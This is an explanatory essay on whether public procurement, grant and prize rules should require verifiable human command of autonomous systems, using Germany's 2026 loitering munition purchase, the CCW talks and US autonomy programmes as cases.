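# Should government procurement and grant rules require verifiable human command of autonomous systems?

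## How public money sets conditions on autonomous systems

Governments buy autonomous systems, fund research on them and offer prizes for them. An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out some of its actions without further human input, such as a warehouse robot that plans its own route or a drone that finds its way after jamming has cut its radio link. Procurement is how a public body acquires goods and services, and a grant is public money for somebody else's project. Both come with conditions, and companies that want the money design their systems to meet them. These conditions can favour machines that need fewer people to run them, and can also require proof that a machine takes certain actions only when a person orders it.

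A German purchase of armed drones in 2026 shows most of the points at which a government can attach such a condition. On 25 February the budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, approved contracts worth €268 million each with two start-ups, Stark Defence for its Virtus drone and Helsing for its HX-2 (Defense News, *Once-reluctant Germany goes big on one-way attack drones*, 2026). Both drones are loitering munitions, which circle over an area with a warhead on board, look for targets and dive into one. The first order covers 2,200 Virtus and 4,300 HX-2 (Großwald, *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*). A third contract, with the arms company Rheinmetall, followed in April with a first order of €300 million (Janes, 2026).

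### A purchase in six phases

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides a typical military purchase into six phases: assessment of operational requirements; specification of technical requirements; exploration of suppliers and solicitation of tenders; evaluation, negotiation and selection; contract and delivery management; and review. With software and AI, the phases often overlap or repeat. The German contracts deliberately allow development, testing and preparation for use to run partly in parallel.

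The first phase establishes what the armed forces lack. The German defence ministry argued that recent wars had shown loitering munitions to be a key capability, and that distance from the target lowers the risk to soldiers. The wording of a need already affects the design. "Hit a vehicle 100 km away" leaves the number of operators open, while "let one soldier run twenty drones" sets the number of drones per operator. At this point, the conditions are mostly policies that bind the ministry's own officials. Table.Media's *AI in weapon systems* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the ministry was planning a document on how far weapons may operate without human control. The ministry can drop a proposal that breaches such a policy, but no company has broken a commitment.

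Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to check whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article contains no separate rule about human orders. Goussac and Boulanin point out that it also doesn't define "new" or "weapon", which leaves open whether a software update requires a new review.

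In the second phase the buyer writes technical requirements, which should be, in Goussac and Boulanin's words, "explicit, testable and contractable". For example, an engineer can test the requirement "The warhead stays safe until the drone receives an authenticated order from a logged-in operator, including when the radio link fails", but can't test "The operator keeps control of the strike" because it specifies nothing to measure. If a testable requirement is mandatory, the buyer can reject any bid, and later any delivered machine, that does not meet it.

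The government's public description doesn't show whether the German specification has such a line. Army Recognition quotes the description in *Germany approves 540m medium range loitering munition procurement from Helsing and Stark*, and it covers medium-range loitering munitions with training equipment, peripheral systems and documentation. The ministry promised that a human always keeps control of the strike, as dts Nachrichtenagentur reported in *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt Beschaffung von "Kamikazedrohnen"*. A promise to the press binds the ministry politically, but it gives the buyer no claim against Stark or Helsing unless the contract contains the same wording or better.

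Suppliers enter in the third phase, where they face eligibility conditions, the pass-or-fail rules that decide whether a bid or project can receive money at all. Most of these rules concern the company, not the machine. A German armed-forces tender on TED (2026), the European Union's online register of public tenders, requires each applicant to sign a declaration that no legal ground for exclusion applies, such as grave professional misconduct, unpaid taxes or the early termination of a previous contract. A firm that cannot truthfully sign risks exclusion however good its product is, so a breach of one contract can count against it in later competitions. A buyer could write a similar rule for the machine and refuse any weapon able to fire without an order, but at this stage it would usually have only the bidder's paperwork as evidence.

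In the fourth phase, evaluation and selection, the buyer ranks eligible bids using award criteria, which are scored factors that each carry a weight. Suppose a tender gives 60 points for accuracy, 30 for price and 10 for evidence of human command. One firm scores 55, 25 and 0, and its rival scores 42, 25 and 10. The first firm wins by 80 to 77 despite showing no evidence of human command. An award criterion can affect who wins, but it does not guarantee a minimum standard, and a bidder's promise becomes enforceable only when the buyer copies it into the contract.

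The public argument over the German drones was mainly about accuracy. Virtus had failed successive live-fire trials watched by British and German evaluators, according to The Jerusalem Post. The head of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, then claimed hit rates above 90 per cent for both drones in later tests, as Kohanets and Frolova reported in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. That figure comes from the buyer. The budget committee still cut the planned total from €4.4 billion to €2 billion because of doubts about the product, according to Mail.ru's summary of a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report.

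The fifth phase, contract and delivery, has the strongest tools because both sides sign the contract's duties and the buyer can tie money to them. Germany ordered a fixed first batch of drones, with no obligation to buy the optional quantity. The drones must pass set qualification tests before the ministry can spend the full sum, and the government can cancel if a manufacturer fails them. STARK (2026) describes its obligation as full delivery of several thousand systems within two years of successful qualification. These terms give a manufacturer a strong reason to take the tests seriously, whatever they measure.

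An acceptance test is the trial a delivered system must pass before the buyer accepts or pays for it. The German qualification serves much the same purpose, and its live-fire part took place largely at the Bundeswehr's weapons test centre in Meppen. Virtus passed that part in late August and HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). According to the German procurement office's release *Loitering Munition* (2026), the drones had to hit their assigned targets reliably and their warheads had to work as intended on arrival. The release mentions the operator's decision when it describes how the weapon functions, but not among the things the live shots had to prove. Showing that a drone never strikes without an order requires a separate test from showing that it strikes when a soldier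 orders it. Overall qualification was still under way in November and may include such a test.

Acceptance tests can also go out of date. The German contracts contain innovation clauses meant to keep the drones up to date, so the software that flies in 2028 may differ from the version that passed in Meppen. Somebody has to decide whether each new version goes back to the test range. A submission in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2510070018*, proposes that government inspectors audit companies and then let them approve their own new hardware and software. This would save time, but it would also let a firm judge for itself whether its updates still meet a condition on human command.

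The last stage is review, in which the defence ministry must report to parliament on the drones every six months. The committee also capped each contract at €1 billion and required renewed approval for anything above that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). If parliament dislikes what it reads, it can refuse further money, which matters a good deal to a start-up, but that would not repair drones already delivered. A German brigade in Lithuania is due to receive the first of them in 2027.

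### Grants, prizes and flexible agreements

Under an ordinary purchase contract, the supplier must deliver goods that match the specification. If they do not match, the buyer can reject them, demand repair, claim damages or terminate the contract. A grant pays towards the cost of a project, and the recipient normally keeps the results. The recipient must do the work it described and follow the programme's rules. If it breaks them, the funder can stop paying or claim money back. The funder usually has no finished machine to reject, and there is no acceptance test unless the programme adds one.

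With a prize, the government pays after the work is done, to whoever meets the published rules first or best. Contestants mostly cover their own costs and the losers owe nothing, but they all build to the rules. If ten teams enter a robot race that disqualifies any team whose operator touches the controls, all ten will work on doing without the operator, though the government will pay only one of them.

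A flexible research agreement falls between a grant and a purchase. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) used such agreements for Replicator, an August 2023 initiative to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Goussac and Boulanin report that the Pentagon issued an open call for commercial technology and used a form of agreement that bypasses the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard American rulebook for government contracts. Most of the standard clauses therefore do not apply by default. The two sides negotiate terms, and the agreement includes a condition on human command if either side asks for it and the other accepts. The Pentagon's internal policy on autonomous weapons still applies, because it binds the department whatever form the agreement takes. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the reviews under that policy fit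 into Replicator's short timetable.

Grants deserve more attention than their size suggests because they come early. When a company wins a grant for a prototype drone, its engineers choose the onboard computer, the radio and the point at which the software either decides to strike or waits for a human decision. If the grant programme gives points for operating without a link to the ground, they will put that decision on board. Two years later, an army looking for drones finds this one on the market and writes its specification with existing products in mind. The army can still pay for changes, but Goussac and Boulanin warn that safeguards left out at the specification stage may be hard to retrofit, and the grant comes even earlier. The faster armies try to buy, the more they rely on finished products, which gives the earlier funder's preferences more influence.

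Ukraine's Brave1, a state initiative that began in April 2023, connects developers with the military and runs an online market where units choose from more than 1,000 products. Technology reportedly has to pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 funds or markets it. Few details of how the review works are public, so it is hard to say how much technology it blocks.

### Autonomous in flight, not in firing

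The definition at the start covers warehouse robots as well as armed drones. The term "autonomous weapon system" is narrower and means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Outlook India (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition. Such a weapon senses heat, movement, shape or speed and compares the readings with a stored target profile, so the person who activates it may not know what it will hit or when.

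People who work on autonomous systems commonly sort them by the human's role in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can step in. These are working labels, and states have not agreed on them as legal categories. A person's actual control depends on the machine's design, how a unit uses it and whether there is time to intervene.

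The labels also fit individual functions better than whole machines. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume from NATO's transformation command, treat autonomy as a capability of a system that exists within an arrangement of organisations, policies and human control. A delivery robot might steer itself along the pavement but wait for a remote worker's approval before crossing a road. According to the ministry, the German drones detect targets with their own sensors, show them to the operator and attack only after the operator releases them. Their flight and search are highly automated, with a human in the loop for the strike. Resistance to jamming does not change this classification, since a drone can navigate without a signal and still need an order to attack. However, designers still have to decide what the drone should do when the order cannot get through.

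A Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians seems to have worked differently. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the station and its onboard software then picked the specific target, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian officials and specialists drew this conclusion from the wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it. If they are right, the Russian and German drones all have a camera, a computer and software that recognises objects. The German drones add a step in which the machine waits for a person, but an outsider cannot tell from the airframe whether a drone has that step.

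In a written question prompted by the purchase of armed drones, members of the German Bundestag described a paradox between the ethical duty of human control and the demand for algorithmic speed. Whoever writes the conditions on public money has to take a position on both. They must decide whether to reward autonomy as such, by giving money or points for reduced human involvement whether or not it produces a better result. They must also decide whether to require verifiable human command, meaning evidence that an identified, authorised person ordered an action or set the limits within which the machine could act, and answers for it. Someone other than the supplier and the operator must be able to check that evidence.

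## Human command, control, judgment and oversight

Rules on autonomous systems describe the human role with four terms: command, control, judgment and oversight. Officials, officers and companies often use them interchangeably, but a system can comply with a rule that uses one term and violate a rule that uses another.

### What each word requires

Human command requires an identified, authorised person who answers for the order a machine acts on or the limits it acts within. That person may give the order long before the machine acts. A naval officer who orders a crew to lay mines has command of the mines, and if one sinks a ferry a month later, investigators know whose order to examine.

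Human control is the ability to direct, limit and stop what a machine does while it operates. Nobody has that ability over a simple sea mine, which explodes under whichever ship triggers it. A person can have control without command, which is the authority to order the machine's use. A thief who hacks a delivery robot and a soldier who fires a drone without permission both control the machine but lack that authority.

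Human oversight, the usual term in civilian rules, means that a person monitors a system and can correct or override it. For example, a supervisor might watch forty warehouse robots on a screen. She didn't assign their tasks and doesn't steer them, but she can halt any of them. Her oversight is only nominal if she lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome, for instance because forty robots are too many to follow or company rules forbid her to halt the line.

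Human judgment is a person's weighing of a particular action, including what the target is, who is nearby and whether to wait. A person can exercise judgment without control, for example by thinking hard about a target and then firing a missile that nobody can recall. An operator with full control can also approve every proposed action without considering it. An inspector can test a stop button and ask for a signed order, but judgment is much harder to check because it happens in a person's head.

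### Two standards for weapons

Meaningful human control is enough control for a person to understand and decide on the use of force. Writers usually credit the phrase to Article 36, a British disarmament group that used it in 2013. The next year, states began talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

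The idea of human control moved the delegates' debate from technology and definitions to the part people play in using force, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In 2019 the treaty's group of governmental experts affirmed eleven guiding principles. One was that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and another called for "a responsible chain of human command and control". The experts did not settle how much human involvement this requires.

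By 2025, treaty proposals mainly used meaningful human control to separate the autonomous weapons they would ban from those they would allow. The ICRC, campaign groups and many governments wanted to ban weapons that operate without such control or that target people, and to require it for all others, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Delegates to the expert group were meanwhile debating the combined phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", Reaching Critical Will reported in *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) still listed the definition of these weapons and how to ensure human control among the main disputes in October 2025.

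The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomous weapons. It does not require a person to approve each engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the people who authorise and operate a weapon must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine, but need not control it constantly. Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

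Suppose an officer sends a munition to search a valley for enemy tanks. She knows the weapon, has read the intelligence and expects no civilians. Under the American standard that may be enough, even though she never sees the tank it hits. A supporter of meaningful human control would ask whether she knew enough about this attack to have decided on it herself, and might want her to see the target first. But supporters haven't agreed on how much is enough either. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls the word "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous. The European Defence Fund has put meaningful human control into its rules, but a test engineer has nothing to measure under either standard until someone lists what the person must know, see and be able to do.

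### Orders given in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests that command can preserve responsibility where constant control is impossible. She starts from the premise that people cannot follow some machines in real time. A cyber defence acts faster than anyone can react, an undersea surveillance vehicle may do almost nothing for long stretches, and a swarm does too many things at once.

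Her solution is modeled on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments doctors should withhold if the patient can no longer decide. In an advance control directive, a commander would similarly record instructions for a machine that will act when nobody can intervene.

The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts, decision scientists and operational staff. They run the mission in simulation, slowing down a cyber defence mission so people can work through each decision, or speeding up an undersea patrol to reach the events that need judgement. They use these runs to decide what the machine may and may not do, and which conditions trigger each action.

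The finished directive describes the machine and its weak points, the terrain and weather it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, the applicable legal duties and the commander's tolerance for risk. It also separates the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised, so that someone is accountable for each. Commanding officers sign it before the operation. Devitt suggests that their superiors should understand every directive their subordinates sign and accept ultimate responsibility. In the field, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, acts within the limits and keeps a record, which it sends to the commander when contact resumes.

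On Devitt's account, the commander who signs is morally responsible only if she is also free to refuse, understands the likely outcomes and has the skill to judge them. If her superiors hid test failures to get her signature, the responsibility does not pass to her. When the commander does meet the conditions, investigators could compare the machine's record with the directive. They would trace a strike within its limits to the person who set them, and a strike outside them to the people who built or tested the machine. This has clear appeal for a government buyer because an outsider can examine a signed order and a log. But Devitt presents the approach as an idea for lawyers and armed forces to develop, and her chapter includes no report of an army trying it.

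An order given hours earlier cannot settle how a machine should respond to situations it meets later. The comparison with medical advance care directives strengthens this worry. Devitt herself cites evidence that these directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations cover every way an illness can develop.

In a military example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks. The drones take only 20 minutes to arrive, but by then the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on a group that no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the swarm should hunt for single tanks that may have belonged to it. It is also unclear whether she would be held responsible if the drones then broke the law of war. Boulanin and colleagues argue that in such cases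 human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute for control measures implemented at the point of use".

Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind and has a narrower range of actions, so a commander may be able to plan acceptable behaviour for some of its functions. This is fairly persuasive for one of her examples, a torpedo sent to disable a ship, but much less so for a drone over a town. The argument also depends on the machine being able to detect when events no longer match the plan. Devitt describes a ground robot that identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when an adversary has put up cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The same sensor data would be used to check the strike against the directive, so the log would record a permitted strike on a truck. The directive could still establish who is responsible for the mistake, but it would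 not prevent it.

### Limits on targets, area and time

Boulanin and colleagues ask whether a weapon's user can be reasonably certain of its effects in the specific place of use, and whether the user exercises judgment and intent in the specific attack. They then list practical measures that help, several of which are limits that someone sets before launch. Those limits belong to command as defined above, though the study treats all the measures as forms of human control.

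An autonomous weapon that can attack only tanks raises fewer concerns than one that can attack any vehicle, because civilians drive vehicles too. People are the hardest case, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded moments before the weapon strikes and become illegal to attack. A target profile based on heat, weight or shape will not reliably detect that change. Programmers can add a no-strike list of schools and hospitals, but it covers only sites that somebody has mapped.

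The longer a weapon searches and the larger the area it covers, the more likely it is that civilians will arrive or the enemy will surrender. A commander can limit it to a marked area and a set number of minutes, and engineers can make it stop, return or destroy itself when it reaches either limit. The armed forces can also restrict civilian access, for instance by declaring a zone at sea closed to civilian ships, but keeping civilians out of a town is much harder.

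Human supervision requires someone who understands the situation throughout and has time to act on it. The delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and a stop order that takes two minutes to arrive may be useless. Boulanin and colleagues expect that weapons that attack people will always need human supervision, or even human approval of each strike. They allow that tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings might be enough in some narrow cases when the targets are objects. The ICRC takes a stricter position and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

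These measures can partly replace each other. If the enemy may jam the radio link, supervision becomes unreliable and control has to depend more on the limits on targets and time. At a workshop in 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC had experts try out combinations on fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. They found that no single combination would suit every situation.

Some requirements for human control are easy to write into a procurement specification. For example, testers can check that a weapon stops searching 20 minutes after launch. But reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects depends on where it is used, which nobody knows when the contract is signed. A procurement rule can therefore require a machine that lets its commander set limits and that stays within them, but the commander still has to choose sensible limits.

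### Five machines

The verdicts below assume that the person giving any order is identified and authorised, and that the equipment works as its maker describes.

| Case | Command | Control | Meaningful human control | Appropriate judgment | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely fired drone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the operator really decides | Yes, if the operator really decides | Yes |
| Munition told to search an area | Yes, within the limits set | Partly: someone can call it off | Disputed | Possibly | Yes, while the link works |
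| Drone that loses its link to jamming | Only for what the earlier order covers | No | Doubtful, unless a person chose the target | Possibly | No |
| Defensive interceptor with seconds to act | Yes, by an order in advance | Over the mode, not each shot | Possibly, with narrow limits | Probably | Nominal for each shot |
| Unarmed robot near people | Only if a named person sets its tasks or limits | Yes, if it has a working stop | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes, if someone has time to step in |

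Even with a remotely fired drone, human command depends on what the operator does. Software may find the target and leave the operator only to approve it. If the operator approves targets without scrutinizing them, Boulanin and colleagues warn, the drone is in effect an autonomous weapon that only appears to be remote-controlled.

The two weapons standards differ most clearly on the search munition. The officer commands it and can call it off through a link, but the weapon selects the tank. Many people would accept that she decided on the attack if the search were limited to ten minutes in an empty desert. But if the weapon searches a wide area for a long time with villages nearby, her order does very little to determine what it will hit.

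When jamming cuts the link, a drone follows the instructions it already carries. It can abandon the attack, continue towards a target that a person chose, or look for a target itself. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 strike on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets on their screens and the drones could adjust their flight even after losing the signal, according to Just Security. A person had therefore still chosen the target even if control ended before impact. A drone that responds to jamming by searching for a new target needs an earlier order that covers the search. It then has the weaknesses of the search munition, and nobody can call it off.

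When many missiles attack a ship, the crew may not have time to approve each shot. They can decide in advance to switch on the automatic mode, restrict it to fast incoming objects and keep civilian aircraft away. But a person can sometimes order each engagement even when the threat is fast. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry described a new interceptor in June whose operator selects the incoming drone and orders the engagement, and the machine then does the rest.

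Neither weapons standard covers an unarmed robot, since it uses no force in the military sense, but it can still hurt someone. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) point out in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that autonomy in unarmed military systems could lead to unintended deaths, and they want developers to record who is responsible for each autonomous capability. Such a record would also help in a warehouse. If scheduling software assigns a robot's tasks, there may be no named person who set its speed near workers, even though a supervisor is watching and the stop button works. A rule requiring oversight would accept this robot, while a rule requiring command would make the operator name the person responsible for those speed limits.

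### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The drone strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station is the best-documented case of a weapon that may have chosen its own target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the Russian drones they examined, investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts reported that it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

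The hardware evidence is fairly strong. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that reporters saw and photographed the Nvidia modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and that Nvidia confirmed the photographed device was its product. The missing antennas are weaker evidence, because a drone on a programmed route would not need them either. The claim about targeting rests mainly on the code, which was interpreted by specialists from a country at war with Russia. The newspaper also did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and that drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building, not the propane tanks that were its supposed target. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone, if the findings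 hold up. It now looks likely that Russia is using drones able to pick a target, and plausible but not established that the drone that killed the three people did so on 6 July.

If the account is right, nobody had control or oversight after launch, but whether anyone had command is less clear. Somebody programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and a Russian officer could argue that this person chose the target and the software only picked the point of impact. Whether the machine "selected a target" then depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. A signed order would have shown investigators who signed it, but would not have protected the people at the station. A rule on command therefore has to specify how precisely the order must describe the target.

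A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts called the drone fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputed this. No outside party had records that could settle the dispute.

### What the UN talks decided in 2026

The CCW's expert group finished three years of work by adopting its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The 128 states agreed to describe lethal autonomous weapons as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026). The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a functionally integrated combination of weapons and "technological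 components", which suggests that a system would still fit the description if its software were separated from its launcher. The description covers the search munition but not a remotely fired drone. People could still dispute what the Zaporizhzhia drone's target was.

The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some of these cuts matter directly for procurement, because grants and early contracts pay for design and development, and traceability would let an investigator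 find out who ordered a strike.

The experts had left open whether their text should become law, and the treaty's review conference considered this in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because the treaty's members decide by consensus, any one of them could block a proposal. After all-night negotiations, the members gave the experts two more years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, as 163 states had urged in a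 UN General Assembly committee in October.

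## Rules that reward autonomy as such

The UN experts have until 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and governments will sign many contracts before then. When officials say a programme supports autonomy, they may be referring to any of three quite different rules.

Earmarks and autonomy scores reward autonomy as such. An earmark sets money aside for autonomous systems, so a shipyard that builds crewed boats cannot compete for a navy's robot-boat budget, however good its boats are. An autonomy score is an award criterion that gives a bid more points the less its machine depends on people. A result score gives points for something the buyer wants done, such as hitting targets under jamming, letting one operator run more machines or keeping soldiers out of danger, so it rewards autonomy only where autonomy improves the result.

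### Two trucks with equal results

Suppose two companies each offer an army a driverless supply truck. In trials, both trucks deliver the same loads in the same time, under the same jamming and at the same price. One operator can run five of either model, and no soldier rides in them. The first truck plans its own route and changes it when the road is blocked. The second follows a route that a person drew before departure, and if the road is blocked, it takes one of the detours she planned in advance.

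The two trucks tie if they are scored on results, but the first wins if they are scored on autonomy. Under an earmark, the outcome depends on the definition in the budget line. If the money is only for vehicles that plan their own routes, the second truck gets nothing.

A buyer might still have a good reason to prefer the first truck, such as that it might cope better with unmapped roads. The buyer could then add an unmapped road to the trial and score the trucks on it. Testers can usually measure a benefit of autonomy if someone can name it. This is harder when the benefit is years away, as in early research.

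The number of machines per operator is the most awkward case. It measures a real result, because a battalion short of soldiers gains a lot if one person can run twenty drones instead of five. But a company can also raise the number by giving the operator fewer decisions to make. If she needs 30 seconds to check each target, checking targets for twenty drones that arrive together takes her ten minutes. The easiest way to improve the score is to let the drones strike without her approval. Scoring results can therefore also push human command out of a design, and a buyer who wants to keep it has to ask for it separately.

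### Scales of autonomy

To give points for autonomy, a buyer has to measure it, and engineers have proposed many scales. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea machines, published a scale with ten levels. In a later revision, a person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Carmakers use a different scale that runs from 0 to 5.

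The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its main complaint was that levels focus on the computer instead of on how the computer and people share the work. That division also changes during a mission, so a single number for the whole machine is misleading. The board thought that arguments over definitions had wasted time and money. It wanted designers to write down which tasks belong to the person and which to the machine in each phase of the mission.

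INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, likewise wants anyone who calls a system autonomous to specify which of its functions are autonomous and within what limits.

Paying for a higher average score on an autonomy scale could distort a weapons contract. Suppose a drone is at level 9 for flight, level 9 for search and only level 5 for the strike, because an operator must approve each attack. Its average is 7.7. The company has already automated nearly everything else, so the obvious way to gain points is to remove the approval. If that moves the strike to level 9, the average rises to 9. The buyer would then pay extra to take a human out of the one decision that most people want a human to make, even though the drone may hit no more targets than before.

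Earmarks need a definition of autonomy too, and experts disagree about where it begins. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system should also cover software that commands munitions and directs forces, so that the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy applies to such software. If officials used that broader definition for a budget line, however, software companies could claim money that Congress had meant for drones.

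### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, put one official in charge of most of the Pentagon's unmanned systems. The order, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (Department of War, 2026), covers small drones, robot boats, ground robots, swarming software and defences against drones, but leaves out the largest existing programmes. The official can direct changes to the armed services' budget requests for these systems, set safety certification standards and decide when a system is ready for mass production. He can also halt a system's fielding, as far as the law allows.

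This works as an earmark because a machine qualifies by its type. But an unmanned machine need not be autonomous. A drone that a soldier steers by video and that strikes only on her command also falls within the portfolio. The order therefore favours machines with nobody on board, which creates less incentive to reduce human command than a preference for machines that make their own decisions would.

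On 30 September Hegseth announced a bigger plan, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which Project Agincourt will prepare. The command would have its own staff, budget and authority to buy equipment, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Hegseth wants it in place by 1 October 2027.

The president can create a command under existing law, the National Law Review explains, but its budget and buying powers may need new legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar command, with its own budget line, into section 917 of its defence bill for fiscal 2027, which would be an earmark in the strictest sense. If Congress does nothing, the project's leaders wrote in a memo of 30 November, Hegseth could delegate the authorities he already has, as reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets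 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The rule for choosing between machines is different because it is meant to score results. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project, set it out in an October letter to industry, which MeriTalk dates to the 19th. "Evidence will decide outcomes," they wrote, and they promised that competitions, exercises and performance in combat would determine which systems grow and which lose their funding. According to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, which dates the outreach to 23 October, every dollar is also supposed to reduce cost or risk. The aim of "winning the cost exchange" in the command's approved mission is also meant to score results. It means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost the United States.

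Project Agincourt thus scores systems on results but reserves the money for autonomous ones. A trial can show which of two robot boats delivers supplies more reliably, but not whether a crewed boat would have done better than both, because nobody entered one. West and Strasiser offer a partial remedy. They want regional commanders to choose their own mix of systems, since a fleet in the Pacific needs different machines from an army in Europe. A commander can then pass over a robot she has no use for.

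Their promise also leaves "good performance" undefined. The project could count a strike that nobody ordered as a failed trial or as a hit, and a company will design its drone differently depending on which it expects.

In a memo dated 1 October, a day after Hegseth's speech, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, called for a single office to buy the Army's priority autonomous systems. He also told officials to prioritise buying and fielding several types by fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028. These include artillery and missiles, combat vehicles, supply boats, reconnaissance systems, machines that clear minefields, and drones and robots that work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft.

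This sets a priority more than it earmarks money, since an Army spokesman could not tell Military Times how the service would pay for the changes. The case for it also varies widely across the list. Clearing a minefield is among the most dangerous jobs in an army, so a machine that does it has an obvious benefit even if it needs constant supervision. Artillery crews are often far from the target already, and the benefit depends on which part of their work the machine takes over. Automating the choice of targets affects human command, unlike automating the loading of shells.

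According to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026), one Army corps will test an autonomous artillery battery and a company of autonomous boats, while others will try armoured reconnaissance, obstacle clearing and air transport. These trials could show where autonomy helps and where it doesn't. But Telle set his deadline before the trials had produced any results, so officials may find it awkward to conclude that a category on his list should wait.

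### How the Drone Dominance Program keeps score

The Pentagon has published more about scoring in the Drone Dominance Program, a two-year, $1 billion plan to buy small attack drones. The Department of War gives a target of more than 200,000 drones by 2027 on the programme's website. Hegseth said the money came from the 2025 budget law, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The money is reserved for these drones, and companies compete for it in a series of trials called Gauntlets.

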